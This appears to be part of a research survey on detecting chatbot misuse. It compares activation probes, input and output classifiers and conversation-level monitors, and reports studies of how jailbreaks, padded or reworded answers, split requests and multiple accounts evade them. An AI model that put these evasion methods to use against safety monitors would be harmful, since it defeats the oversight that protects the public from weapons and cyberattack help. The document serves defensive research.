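| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks told as stories missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
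| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

With a moving average, the linear probe worked on long prompts, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. Attention alone didn't solve the problem of length, because many ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens each counted a thousand times as much as an ordinary token, they would have only a tenth of the total weight among 900,000 ordinary tokens. The windowed probe handled long prompts well without being trained on any. An ordinary attention probe matched it only after training on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources.

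The text classifier in the last column is the guarded model itself, so the comparison bears directly on the argument for probes. On known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix, the windowed probe missed far fewer attacks than the model did when asked to classify them. Kramár and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against ciphers. On stories, however, the probe missed more attacks than the model did. It missed 42.5%, even though the model had understood the stories well enough to give harmful help and recognised most of them when asked. The meaning may have been clearer in other layers, or only once the model began to answer.

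Overall, the best probes performed almost as well as the language models. The paper's text ranks one probe above all the language models, but its results table gives that probe a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences mean little given the large uncertainty. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the windowed probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty was again large. According to the paper, its methods do little against adaptive attacks.

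### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

An agent's session can run for hours and contain one harmful step among many harmless ones. A probe trained on a single label per conversation gets little information about which step was harmful. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection AI published a probe that addresses this problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided conversations into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation. A language model then labeled over a million chunks by answering a series of questions about the company's policy on cyberattacks.

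Their probe reads one layer of the company's Beam model. It updates a running summary of 128 numbers at every token, so a score can depend on earlier text. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on whole-conversation labels. They measured both with a version of the AUC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. Chunk labels were much better for locating harmful requests, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.64 for conversation labels. Conversation labels were slightly better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 compared with 0.95.

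The main test used 6,282 conversations that the probe had not trained on. Each monitor used a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 10.8% of harmless ones. Kimi K3, a large language model instructed to classify the text, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks and flagged 7.2% of harmless ones. A comparison with another language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, is fairer because, at a stricter setting, it and the probe both flagged 1.6% of harmless chunks. The probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks at that setting, and GLM caught 36.8%.

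Most of this advantage came from locating harm within conversations. At the 5% setting, the probe detected 94.1% of conversations that contained harm and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, with similar false-positive rates. Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks were in conversations that contained harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers inspected these flagged chunks, many looked harmful, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

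The comparison doesn't show that activations are a better signal than text, because the probe was trained on a million labels from the same process that labeled the test set, whereas the language models received only a written policy. Anthropic's comparison is more informative because its text classifiers also had specialized training. Its probe performed about as well as the better of them.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts against Beam, and 1,282 had succeeded. The probe flagged 1,195 of the successful attacks, 1,171 of them before the answer began. Counting only the 87 it missed, the attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The missed attacks covered 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Shade got no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to the probe.

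On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. With the stricter thresholds, Kimi K3 caught 57.6% of harmful requests and flagged 0.13% of harmless ones, while the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests but flagged 2% of harmless ones. In an agent's long sessions, both kinds of monitor became less accurate as the preceding text grew, but the probe remained more accurate.

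The source of the training data mattered more. Measured by the same version of the AUC, a probe trained only on synthetic red-team conversations scored 0.94 on new conversations of the same kind but 0.70 on conversations from real use and outside vendors. A probe trained on about the same amount of data from all these sources scored 0.93 and 0.84, respectively. A probe that does well on a developer's own simulated attacks may therefore do much worse on real traffic.

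## Which signals survive rewording and unfamiliar attacks

Like Reflection AI's probe, any monitor can do worse on attacks that differ from its training data. Attackers reword prompts that stop working and invent tricks that no developer has examples of. A monitor works better on these attacks if it relies on a signal that attackers can't easily change.

### What the attacker has to change

Suppose a customer tries to get the bakery's secret recipe by sending a role-play copied from the internet, followed by nonsense that a search program produced. A monitor could respond to the nonsense, well-known phrases in the role-play, the mention of a secret recipe, the customer's purpose, or the recipe in the answer. The table orders these signals from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

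| Signal | How the customer can remove it | What this costs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Odd character statistics | Use a trick written in ordinary prose | Almost nothing |
| Known phrases | Put the role-play in fresh words | A few minutes of writing |
| Apparent subject | Use another language, a metaphor or scattered pieces | The chatbot may misunderstand the request |
| Intention | Suggest a different purpose, or reveal the real one gradually | The chatbot may answer the harmless question it seems to be getting |
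| The answer's content | Have the chatbot write the recipe in a form the monitor misses | The chatbot has to manage it, and the result has to be usable |

Attackers can remove nonsense strings and familiar jailbreak phrases from a request and still ask for the same harmful information. They can't give up their harmful intention without giving up the attack, but a monitor can only infer that intention from text the attackers choose. The harmful information itself has to appear in the answer in some form, because it is what the attackers want.

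This order describes what is hard for attackers and doesn't account for what is easy for classifiers, so a badly trained output monitor could still do worse than a good input monitor.

### Six input defences against fluent prompts

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of defences that rely on the easily removed signals. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including forums, code repositories and academic papers, and added some of their own. The prompts read like ordinary prose and use role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They ran the prompts against six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which produced 13,800 records across all defences and settings. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what the data should look like if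 that assumption is false.

Five of the defences work on single prompts. Four were described earlier: SmoothLLM's random typos, erase-and-check, semantic smoothing and the perplexity filter. The fifth, self-denoised smoothing, hides 30% of the words in a prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such versions. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four models | Mean of all six |
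|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% | 11.5% |

The perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The 3,000 records are less evidence than they seem, since they come from the same 100 prompts, scored at five thresholds for each of six models. Even so, catching none of 100 prompts suggests that the detector would catch fewer than 4% of prompts like these. (A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 records, which may explain the lower figure for Phi-4.)

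Erase-and-check deleted up to half of each prompt, or about 198 tokens on average, but its filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict, so the erasing revealed nothing. Semantic smoothing preserves a prompt's meaning, which is where the attack lay in these prompts. Self-denoised smoothing has a similar problem, because the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play is to restore it. It halved the attack success rate on Granite, by far the largest improvement in the table and very unlikely to be chance, but the rate on Phi-4 went up.

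Pratap and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that defences can make models less safe. Attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. But five of those 11 involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which in their published form either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so they can't make a model more willing to comply. Those five increases, including one from 0% to 11%, probably reflect random variation between runs or some detail of the test setup, and the same could be true of the other six. The largest increase, SmoothLLM's 14 points on Phi-4, has a p-value of about 0.03, without correction for the 30 comparisons.

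The audit shows much more clearly that the defences gave little protection. Nobody had tuned the prompts to get past them, so a determined attacker should do at least as well. However, the audit didn't include a large classifier trained to recognise misuse, such as Anthropic's, so its results don't extend to input monitors in general. It also used Llama Guard 3 to label which attacks had succeeded, although people checked some of the labels.

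### A conversation monitor that missed most jailbreaks

The sixth defence is meant for attackers who split a request into several harmless-looking messages. It reads the conversation after each message and keeps a running total of the evidence:

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is positive if message $i$ looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation, and negative if it looks more harmless. The monitor raises an alarm when the total $G_i$ reaches a threshold. The total can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't offset an attack by making small talk beforehand.

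Suppose the alarm threshold is 3. If a customer keeps pressing for the secret recipe, the messages might score 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, which sets off the alarm at the third message. Another customer's questions about moist cakes, warm spices, what goes with rosewater, and then quantities might score −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The running total, which can't fall below 0, is then 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, so the alarm stays off. Statisticians have proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, rules like this detect a change about as quickly as possible in the worst case. But the proof holds only if the messages in an attack score above zero on average.

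Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 conversations of four turns each, and the model gave harmful help in 2,526. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.1%) and in 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), so an alarm was slightly more likely when an attack failed than when it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help in 75.7% of its conversations but set off the alarm in only 12.7%. Gemma 4 gave harmful help in 21.0% and set off the alarm in 26.8%.

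The 15.1% is for conversations the researchers call clean because the model gave no harmful help, but the users may not have been innocent. All 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, which would make these alarms like the flag on exchange B in the first section. If so, the monitor detected 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 13.8%. That is still poor, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag ordinary customers.

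Pratap and colleagues also had to build part of the monitor themselves. Its original developers, who had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, had not specified how to combine the evidence from different messages, so the researchers chose the running total. Half of the scores came from a keyword matcher, which can't recognise reworded requests. The other half came from a language model, but the audit doesn't include separate results for it. A capable model that judged each conversation as a whole might have done much better.

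### Phrases, subject and intention

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers more of the signals. Its results for Llama 3 8B, described earlier, are hard to interpret because that model refuses most attacks even without a monitor. The researchers repeated the tests on Vicuna 13B, an older open model that refuses fewer attacks and so leaves more for the monitors to catch. The table gives attack success rates for five of the nine attacks.

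| Monitor | Machine-made suffixes | Jailbreaks posted online | Mutated templates | Split and disguised requests | Requests in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 47.4% | 82% | 78% | 25.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 47.4% | 87% | 78% | 25.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 2% | 0% | 2% | 77% | 25.4% |
| Llama Guard on the request | 37% | 19.4% | 81% | 65% | 25.1% |
| SelfDefend, looking for harmful parts | 8% | 5.0% | 19% | 33% | 18.7% |
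| SelfDefend, looking for the intention | 8% | 5.7% | 21% | 1% | 12.7% |
| WildGuard on the request | 1% | 0.7% | 1% | 33% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard on request and answer | 4% | 6.6% | 41% | 9% | 19.4% |
| GuardReasoner on the request | 0% | 0% | 4% | 15% | 5.7% |
| GuardReasoner on request and answer | 3% | 5.0% | 48% | 4% | 6.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped almost all the attacks with machine-made suffixes but was no use against the others. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had posted online and nearly all the attacks that a program had created by mutating such prompts. It did almost nothing against disguised requests or requests in Bengali. One would expect these results from a monitor that has learned what jailbreaks usually look like, and Prompt Guard may have been trained on some of the same prompts.

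SelfDefend compares subject and intention most cleanly, because only its instructions changed. In one version, the checking model looked for harmful parts of the request, and in the other it first summarised what the user wanted. The two did about equally well on the first three attacks, but disguised requests succeeded 33% of the time when the model looked for harmful parts and 1% of the time when it looked for the intention. Splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces removes the harmful parts, but the guarded model must still be able to work out what the attacker wants, and another model can work it out too.

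Models' own refusals also depend partly on how a request is worded. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) rewrote harmful requests in unfamiliar literary styles, and many models that had refused the direct versions refused the rewritten ones much less reliably.

The results for WildGuard and GuardReasoner show that a trained classifier can do well on requests alone. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) also found that fine-tuned safety classifiers held up well against rewording. Template jailbreaks succeeded 1% of the time, and attacks that a model reworded over several rounds succeeded 3.3% of the time, although the attacker had fewer attempts than usual. The classifiers were much more vulnerable to machine-made suffixes, so a perplexity filter may detect the attacks that defeat a good classifier. Running both takes little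 compute, but the Purple Problem experiment shows that an attacker who knows about the perplexity filter can get around it.

Leong also tried to detect unfamiliar attacks by comparing a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its scores on normal traffic, and raising an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. This worked in 87% of the tests, after about 40 prompts on average with the 100-score window. But the unfamiliar traffic in these tests was mostly harmful prompts, whereas in real use a single attacker among thousands of customers would hardly change the distribution. The method seems better suited to detecting when a new attack has become popular.

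Reading the answer as well as the request helped most against disguised requests, where the attack success rate fell from 33% to 9% with WildGuard and from 15% to 4% with GuardReasoner. Against mutated templates, it made the monitors much worse. This attack keeps changing its template until one works, using up to 200 queries, so each monitor faced different prompts. The monitors did worse possibly because one that reads only requests flags nearly all the variants as jailbreaks, while one that also reads answers gives the attacker many chances to get a harmful answer past it. The template could also have misled the monitors that read answers, since they read the template too.

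The mutated templates alone account for the difference in the averages on Vicuna. Over all nine attacks, the success rate was 18.5% when WildGuard read only requests and 22.5% when it also read answers. For GuardReasoner, the rates were 15.6% and 19.2%. Without the mutated templates, the rates were 20.6% and 20.2% for WildGuard, and 17.0% and 15.6% for GuardReasoner. These comparisons leave out false alarms, which were more frequent for the monitors that read only requests.

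### Anthropic's test with unfamiliar attacks

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first pair of trained input and output classifiers on attacks that differed from the training examples. They started with ten questions about chemical weapons and combined jailbreak techniques from published papers, their own attempts to break earlier classifiers, and a library of ciphers, translations and rewrites. They kept only prompts that got harmful answers from a model without safety training. Of these, 5,681 used techniques that had not been used to expand the classifiers' training data. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers.

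A language model decoded any disguised answers, then graded them. A successful answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answers, including two distinct harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help in 86% of the attempts with only its own safety training, and in under 5% with the two classifiers added.

This is strong evidence that trained classifiers can stop attacks they haven't seen before, much stronger than anything in the audit's results for simpler defences. But it covers only unfamiliar techniques, applied to a subject the classifiers had trained on. The attempts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could learn from failures. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds based on performance on the larger collection these attempts came from, which may have made the result look slightly better.

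Sharma and colleagues also measured the two classifiers separately. The output classifier did better than the input classifier on the unfamiliar attacks, and better on these than on familiar ones. This could mean that answers are the more robust signal, but the researchers suggest two other explanations.

One limitation is that the answers may not have been unfamiliar to the output classifier. The researchers held out techniques for changing requests, which the classifier never reads, and nothing guaranteed that the answers would differ from those in its training data. The test therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar kind of answer. But the result does fit the argument for output monitors, which is that new ways of asking often lead to the same answers.

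The other explanation is that the unfamiliar attacks more often reduced the model's ability to write reasonable-looking text, as the researchers found in preliminary experiments. They suspect that the output classifier was more likely to flag the strange answers that resulted. If so, part of the classifier's lead came from this damage. That part should shrink as models improve, because Zhu and colleagues found that newer Claude models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken.

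The input classifier's disadvantage may shrink as well. When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger input classifiers had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. More training data also helped, and adding more kinds of rewriting to that data generally did too.

### When only the answer's form changes

Attackers can also try to change the form of the answer by asking for a story, a list, another language, or a harmless essay wrapped around the harmful part. Several studies have tested automatic judges on such changes. The judges would make similar mistakes if used as output monitors, although most of them also read the request.

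*Know Thy Judge* tested judges on answers in other formats besides the stories described earlier, and on answers with harmless text added. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge missed. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each one changes the share by two percentage points.

| Judge | Original answer | Bullet points | News style | Long harmless text after it | Harmless text before and after it |
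|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting harmful answers as bullet points made almost no difference, and a news style worked only against the HarmBench classifier. Padding the answers with harmless text was far more effective. WildGuard had missed the fewest harmful answers in their original form, but missed all of them with enough padding. The HarmBench classifier missed fewer padded answers at first, but missed 94% when the researchers made the text at the end much longer.

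Padding at the end should be less of a problem for a streaming monitor, which can stop the answer before the model writes the padding. Padding at the beginning or spreading the harmful part thinly through the answer could still get past the monitor.

Zhou and colleagues made smaller changes, adding only a sentence or two. The judges had different weaknesses. The opening refusal that often misled GPT-4o-mini reversed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. The university-course framing that worked best on Llama Guard 4 reversed 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess which judge the provider uses. Asking the same judge again doesn't help, since nearly all of Llama Guard 4's mistakes with the course framing recurred in each of three repeats.

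Neither of these weaknesses appeared when the judges assessed answers about malware and hacking, but both judges often failed on disinformation. The researchers suggest that a framing sentence blends in with prose but not with code. Additions that changed only the tone and made no new claim reversed about 2% of these two judges' verdicts. Some additions made judges stricter. When harmful answers ended with a warning never to try any of this, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 that it had previously missed and still caught all those it had caught before.

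Ordinary paraphrasing can change a safety classifier's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to reword answers and ran the results through six open safety classifiers. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave a refusal that mentioned "unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Of the answers that a classifier had confidently judged unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it judged safe, while fewer than 1% of the answers it had confidently judged safe had one that it judged unsafe.

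These figures overstate how often a single rewording works, because a set counted even if only one paraphrase changed the verdict. The original verdict could also have been the wrong one. The prompts came from a collection about toxic language, so the results may not apply to weapons or cyberattacks. Still, it is worrying that rewording turned "unsafe" into "safe" more often than the reverse.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each classifier to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Using the average score as the target made the classifiers more consistent, but partly by pushing them towards calling everything safe. A target that followed the main cluster of scores, leaning slightly towards unsafe, worked better. It cut the average rate of reversals by 44% to 81% and improved accuracy on a separate benchmark for five of the six classifiers. Results were mixed for styles missing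 from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In the larger version of Llama Guard 3, reversals of confident "unsafe" verdicts fell from 58% to 37%, but reversals of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6% to 10%.

There is less evidence on changes of language. In the Bengali tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard, GuardReasoner and Llama Guard did no better on Vicuna when they read the answer as well as the request. Vicuna probably replied in Bengali, and a classifier that can't read Bengali requests probably can't read Bengali answers either.

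### What the advantage of reading answers consists of

Developers have to anticipate less when they classify answers rather than requests, because a new way of asking for the recipe often leads to an answer much like those in the training data. None of these studies shows that classifiers recognise harm more easily in answers than in requests.

This advantage shrinks when the trick also changes how the answer is written. If an attacker asks for a bedtime story, a Bengali translation or a long essay with the recipe in the middle, the output monitor also has to judge unfamiliar text. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer mistakes once Zhou and colleagues told it to ignore tone, so these tricks help an attacker much less against a monitor that judges content than against one that responds to tone. To judge the content of a coded answer, the monitor also needs to see the request.

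To measure the advantage, researchers would have to train input and output monitors of the same size on the same exchanges, set both to the same false-positive rate, and test them on unfamiliar ways of both asking and answering. None of the studies described here did all of this.

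## Harmful help spread over many harmless-looking answers

The harmful information that an attacker wants doesn't all have to appear in one answer. An attacker can divide a task into parts that each have an innocent use, ask for them separately, and put the answers together outside the chatbot. A monitor that judges one answer at a time can then be right every time and still miss the harm. (A request scattered through a single prompt is a different trick, because the model still gives the harmful answer in one piece.)

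### The mosaic argument

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues named such requests mosaic prompts. They write a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\}),$$

where the $e_i$ are harmless parts and $S$ is the structure that shows how they fit together. If the attacker asks for each part in a new conversation, a filter that checks one part has access to neither the others nor $S$. Checking the requests helps little, because a request for a harmless part is usually harmless too.

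Suppose a rival knows the recipe for the bakery's secret cake except for two flavourings, which must be among 20 that the bakery buys. The bakery wants to keep people with allergies safe, so its monitor allows answers about a single ingredient and blocks only answers that give away the recipe. The rival goes through the flavourings one at a time, asking in a separate conversation whether the cake contains each one.

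| Question | Answer | Pairs of flavourings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (before the first question) | – | 190 |
| Does it contain cinnamon? | No | 171 |
| Ginger? | No | 153 |
| Almond? | No | 136 |
| Cardamom? | Yes | 16 |
| Vanilla? | No | 15 |
| Orange? | No | 14 |
| Rosewater? | Yes | 1 |

Most of these answers rule out at most about a tenth of the remaining pairs. The answer about cardamom reveals more, but a customer with a cardamom allergy needs that answer. The monitor makes no mistake at any step, yet the rival has the recipe after seven answers. In the worst case, the rival would need 19 answers.

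Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case. Suppose the chatbot can only reply "We open at nine" or "We open at ten". A customer could tell it to convert the recipe into ones and zeros, using one sentence for 1 and the other for 0. Each reply would give one digit, so a 300-character recipe, at eight digits per character, would take 2,400 questions. Unlike the harmless-looking allergy questions, every request here includes a strange instruction, so an input monitor could stop this method.

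The researchers acknowledge that the argument holds only if the attacker knows the structure. Someone could get a recipe from a chatbot one letter at a time, but only if they already knew the recipe. The rival needed to know how to bake the cake, how many flavourings were secret, and which ones were possible.

### Who does the dividing

Dividing a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests takes expertise, which is the main reason to doubt that it helps attackers much. A novice may not know what the parts of the project are or whether an answer is right, and an expert needs less help. The counterargument is that a second AI model without safeguards can divide the project for a novice.

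Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with a weak model that answers anything and strong models that refuse harmful questions. They define the uplift from an attack as

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}},$$

the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help minus the share that the weak model completes alone. From 4,800 generated candidates, they kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. The weak model, Qwen 2.5 7B, turned each question into milder ones, sent those to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

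| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the questions made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. The weak model learned to divide questions better from 700 examples that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for harmless exam questions, so an attacker could get such examples from a model with safeguards. Even without this training, the figure for GPT-5 was 45.3%.

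Some of this success is probably luck. If the questions have four options each, like those in the dataset the researchers adapted, an attacker would score 50.6% by learning the answers to about a third of them and guessing the rest. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the milder questions, so many of the parts didn't look harmless enough for it to answer. Choosing among given answers is also much easier than carrying out a project.

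Testing with working programs avoids guesswork. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 491 synthetic hacking tasks that two commercial models refused when given whole. An open model with 35 billion parameters, whose refusals the researchers had removed, planned how to divide each task, sent each request once to a protected model, and assembled the results. For 262 tasks (53%), every part and the finished program passed their tests.

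The tasks consisted of two to six separately testable functions, which makes them easier to divide than many real projects. The same reservation applies to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents whose designers built the tasks to be divisible. An automatic divider split 253 tasks into six parts on average.

Some misuse takes hardly any skill to divide into harmless-looking requests, because its parts are already separate tasks. Brown and colleagues mention people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities, asking for cover letters and answers to interview questions. AI agents can also divide the work themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others.

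Being unable to divide a task therefore seems to be only a weak barrier for novices when the task is a set of questions or a short program. It may still matter for long practical projects, where the attacker has to notice when an answer is wrong, but these experiments didn't test such projects.

### Adding up evidence over a conversation

If all the parts arrive in one conversation, a monitor can add up the evidence as it goes. The running total that missed most jailbreaks in the audit described earlier is a standard rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In its standard form, message $m_i$ adds a score of

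$$\ell_i = \ln \frac{p_1(m_i)}{p_0(m_i)}$$

to the total, where $p_1(m_i)$ is the probability of the message in an attack and $p_0(m_i)$ is its probability in an ordinary conversation. As before, the total can't fall below zero.

Suppose allergy questions make up 60% of a rival's messages but 20% of an ordinary customer's. Each allergy question scores $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$, and any other message scores $\ln(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$. If the rival asks two allergy questions, makes a remark about the weather, and asks two more, the total goes 1.10, 2.20, 1.50, 2.60, 3.70. With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at the fifth message. If the rival instead puts two harmless messages after every allergy question, the total goes 1.10, 0.41, 0 and repeats, so the alarm never goes off.

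The rule fails completely if attackers send the same kinds of messages as everyone else in the same proportions. Then $p_1$ and $p_0$ are equal, every score is $\ln 1 = 0$, and the total never changes. Lowering the threshold can't help, because attackers and other users have the same total.

A monitor can do better by scoring each message in light of the earlier ones. Many people are allergic to almonds, but very few are allergic to all of cinnamon, ginger, almonds and cardamom, so the fourth question is suspicious after the other three, even though it wouldn't be on its own. In practice, a language model reads the whole conversation. According to Sun and colleagues, such monitors did well in earlier studies when they had the entire history from which the attacker combined answers. An attacker can prevent this by starting a new conversation for each part.

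### Judging users instead of prompts

The provider can respond by keeping a history for each account, which Brown and colleagues compared with judging prompts one at a time. Llama Guard 3 was barely better than guessing at recognising single parts of harmful questions (AUC 0.60), and did somewhat better on jailbreaks (0.71). Training it on examples of both attacks raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89. The harmless prompts in this test were parts of questions on similar subjects that models normally answer, so the subject was little help in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

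The researchers first had a monitor read each user's latest prompts, fewer than 100 at a time. This worked well if about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but attackers could send harmless filler until the harmful prompts were no longer among the latest ones. They then selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for judging single prompts to 0.86 for judging users. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

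Filler still caused many more false alarms. One likely reason is that some harmless prompts score high by chance. If one in ten scored as high as a real part, 300 harmless prompts would fill all 30 places. The method also assumes that the provider has kept the requests and can trace them all to the same user.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has had contracts with many companies under which it stores none of their prompts or answers. In June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, or runs a long espionage campaign.

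Companies in regulated industries found these terms difficult, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced an alternative in September 2026. The alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The table compares it with the standard arrangement.

| | Standard 30-day storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
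|---|---|---|
| Location of prompts and answers | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | The customer's own cloud account |
| Search for patterns | Automated | Automated |
| Human review of flagged conversations | A few approved reviewers, whose access Anthropic logs | The customer's own staff |

Customers can encrypt the stored conversations with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case. Pogorelec notes that it contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports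 back to Anthropic.

The promise not to keep data may have an exception. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. The passage doesn't exempt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

This division of labour makes sense if the customer is honest and the problem is a rogue employee, a stolen password or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It's a poor fit if the company itself is the attacker, because the alert would go to the people it is about, and they could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should make this less likely. The announcement includes no recall or false-positive rate, so it is hard to judge yet how much misuse the system detects.

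### Accounts that nobody can link

An attacker who uses several accounts creates a problem that better classification can't solve. Suppose three new customers write to the bakery, one asking about cinnamon, one about cardamom and one about rosewater. They could be strangers with allergies or one rival with three accounts. The bakery receives the same messages either way, so any monitor has to make the same decisions in both cases.

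Sun and colleagues prove that reading the answers or the activations doesn't help detect this kind of misuse, because the guarded model computes both from the same requests. Input monitors, output monitors, exchange monitors and activation probes all lack information about who will combine the answers.

The provider can still stop such attacks by blocking harmless users as well. An attacker needs every part, so it's enough to block one, and the cheapest to block is the part that the fewest harmless users request. Say 20 customers with real allergies ask the rarest of the rival's questions for every time the rival asks it. Blocking that question always stops every rival but turns away 20 customers each time. Blocking it half the time stops half the rivals and turns away 10. If the bakery is willing to turn away $B$ harmless customers per attack, the best it can achieve against a rival who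 tries once is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{20}\right).$$

In one of the researchers' datasets, with 91 tasks, an ideal monitor that knew exactly which function each request provides would have had to block 17.5% of harmless requests for the same functions (1,998 of 11,393) to stop every attack in this way. The researchers also tested ten actual policies, allowing them to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits. On kinds of tasks that the defences hadn't trained on, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

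The provider is better off if harmless users have long-standing accounts and attackers have new ones, because it can then refuse to help new accounts with the sensitive parts of a task. But this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying. Suppose a task has four parts and the provider blocks 80% of the requests for each. An attacker who tries each part once gets all four 0.16% of the time, but one who can make up to 20 independent attempts per part gets all four 95% of the time. Attackers can also learn from what gets through. In the researchers' tests, an attacker that did so succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that always used the same approach.

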